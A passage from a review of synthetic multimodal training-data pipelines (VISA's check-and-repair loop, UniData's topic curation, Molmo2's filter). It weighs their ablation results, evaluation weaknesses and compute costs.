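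The filter also left few examples about mathematics and diagrams, which the researchers attribute to lower-quality questions about complex images. They take the high average score as a sign of quality, but they had selected the examples by that score. They did not train models with and without the filter, so its effect on them is unknown.

The US agencies allege that Alibaba used distillation to improve its Qwen models, which generated two of the three open-generator datasets in the table. If that is true, the text in those two datasets may indirectly carry traits of GPT or Claude. Molmo2's stronger versions are also built on Qwen language models. The version built on OLMo averages 59.7 instead of 63.1, though it is slightly smaller and OLMo may simply be a weaker language model.

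### VISA: checking and repairing each example

Some pipelines of 2026 check examples as they generate them. Zeng and colleagues aimed to teach a model to follow detailed requests, such as describing two objects in exactly 50 words without naming a colour. The generator works in a loop:

1. It examines an image and selects the kinds of requirement that suit it. It can also propose new kinds, each with its own method of checking.
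2. It drafts four instructions and answers the one least like those already accepted.
3. Programs check requirements such as word counts, and a language model judges those that concern content or the image. If the example fails, the generator repairs it, for up to three attempts, or discards it.
4. The student model tries the accepted instruction. The system records which requirements it failed and generates more of that kind later.

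About 35% of the accepted examples had needed at least one repair. The team tested the loop's parts by training Qwen3.5-4B on data from simpler versions of the loop. The benchmark has 300 items on requirements for the answer and 100 that depend more on understanding the image.

| Training data | Requirements | Image understanding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| Generated in a single pass | 64.9 | 46.0 | 60.2 |
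| With checks and repair | 65.6 | 48.0 | 61.2 |
| With checks, repair and memory | 67.1 | 51.0 | 63.1 |
| Full system | 67.2 | 54.0 | 63.9 |

Data generated in a single pass made the model better at following requirements but apparently worse at understanding images. The full system removed most of this loss. With only 100 items, one answer changes the score by a full point, so the small differences between rows are uncertain. Memory contributed at least as much as repair, which suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as their correctness.

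The checks do not seem to have reduced hallucination. The model's score on HallusionBench, a hallucination test, fell from 56.0 to 54.1 after training on the full dataset. It rose to 57.5 only when the team used the same checks as rewards in reinforcement learning. A check on whether an answer meets its requirements can miss a false statement that no requirement covers.

People agreed with about 95% of a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts. Examples have an average of 4.87 requirements each. If the judge assessed all of them and its errors were independent, about 22% of examples would have at least one verdict that a person would dispute. The real share should be lower because programs check some requirements. If the judge and the generator are the same model, as the setup suggests, they may also miss the same errors, like the related models that HalluciDoctor used for repair and evaluation.

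### UniData: human choice of topics

Tang and colleagues chose 90 topics by hand to balance subjects and cultures, and GPT-4o combined random pairs of topics, such as cooking and chemistry, into scenarios. Annotators removed implausible and repeated scenarios before GPT-4o wrote dialogues of 5 to 30 rounds with images, music, maps and other material. The researchers say this human oversight reduces the generator's biases, but they do not measure bias with and without it, and they leave audits to future work.

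They did test two automatic steps in the pipeline they trained on these dialogues. One expands a user's keywords into varied scenarios. The other compares each new round with earlier ones and adjusts the generation settings if the similarity score is above 0.4 (too similar) or below 0.05 (unrelated).

| Version | Reasonableness | Clarity | Detail | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without expansion | 0.557 | 0.518 | 0.607 | 0.550 |
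| Without correction | 0.648 | 0.489 | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Full pipeline | 0.661 | 0.527 | 0.667 | 0.682 |

Both steps raised every score. However, GPT-4o gave the scores by comparing the results with reference dialogues it had written, so the scores partly measure resemblance to GPT-4o. In a separate study, 15 people preferred the full pipeline to VIGC and the GPT-4 version of Self-Instruct on all four criteria, but they did not judge the versions without expansion or correction.

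The correction step also runs while each image is still a text prompt, so it can catch prompts that don't fit the conversation but can't detect whether the generated images match their prompts.

### What the methods cost

None of these papers gives the price of its data, but some report how long the work took. PixMo's 1.3 million spoken descriptions each last a minute or more, so they total at least 21,700 hours of speech. Training the seven-billion-parameter Molmo took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

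VISA takes about 20 seconds of computing per accepted example with one copy of the generator, or roughly 87 hours for the dataset. A PixMo annotator spends at least three times as long speaking about each image, though the resulting caption probably contains more information than a VISA answer. Training the two models in UniData's pipeline took about 200 hours of processor time on Nvidia's older A100 chips. This excludes the unreported cost of having GPT-4o write 20,000 dialogues.
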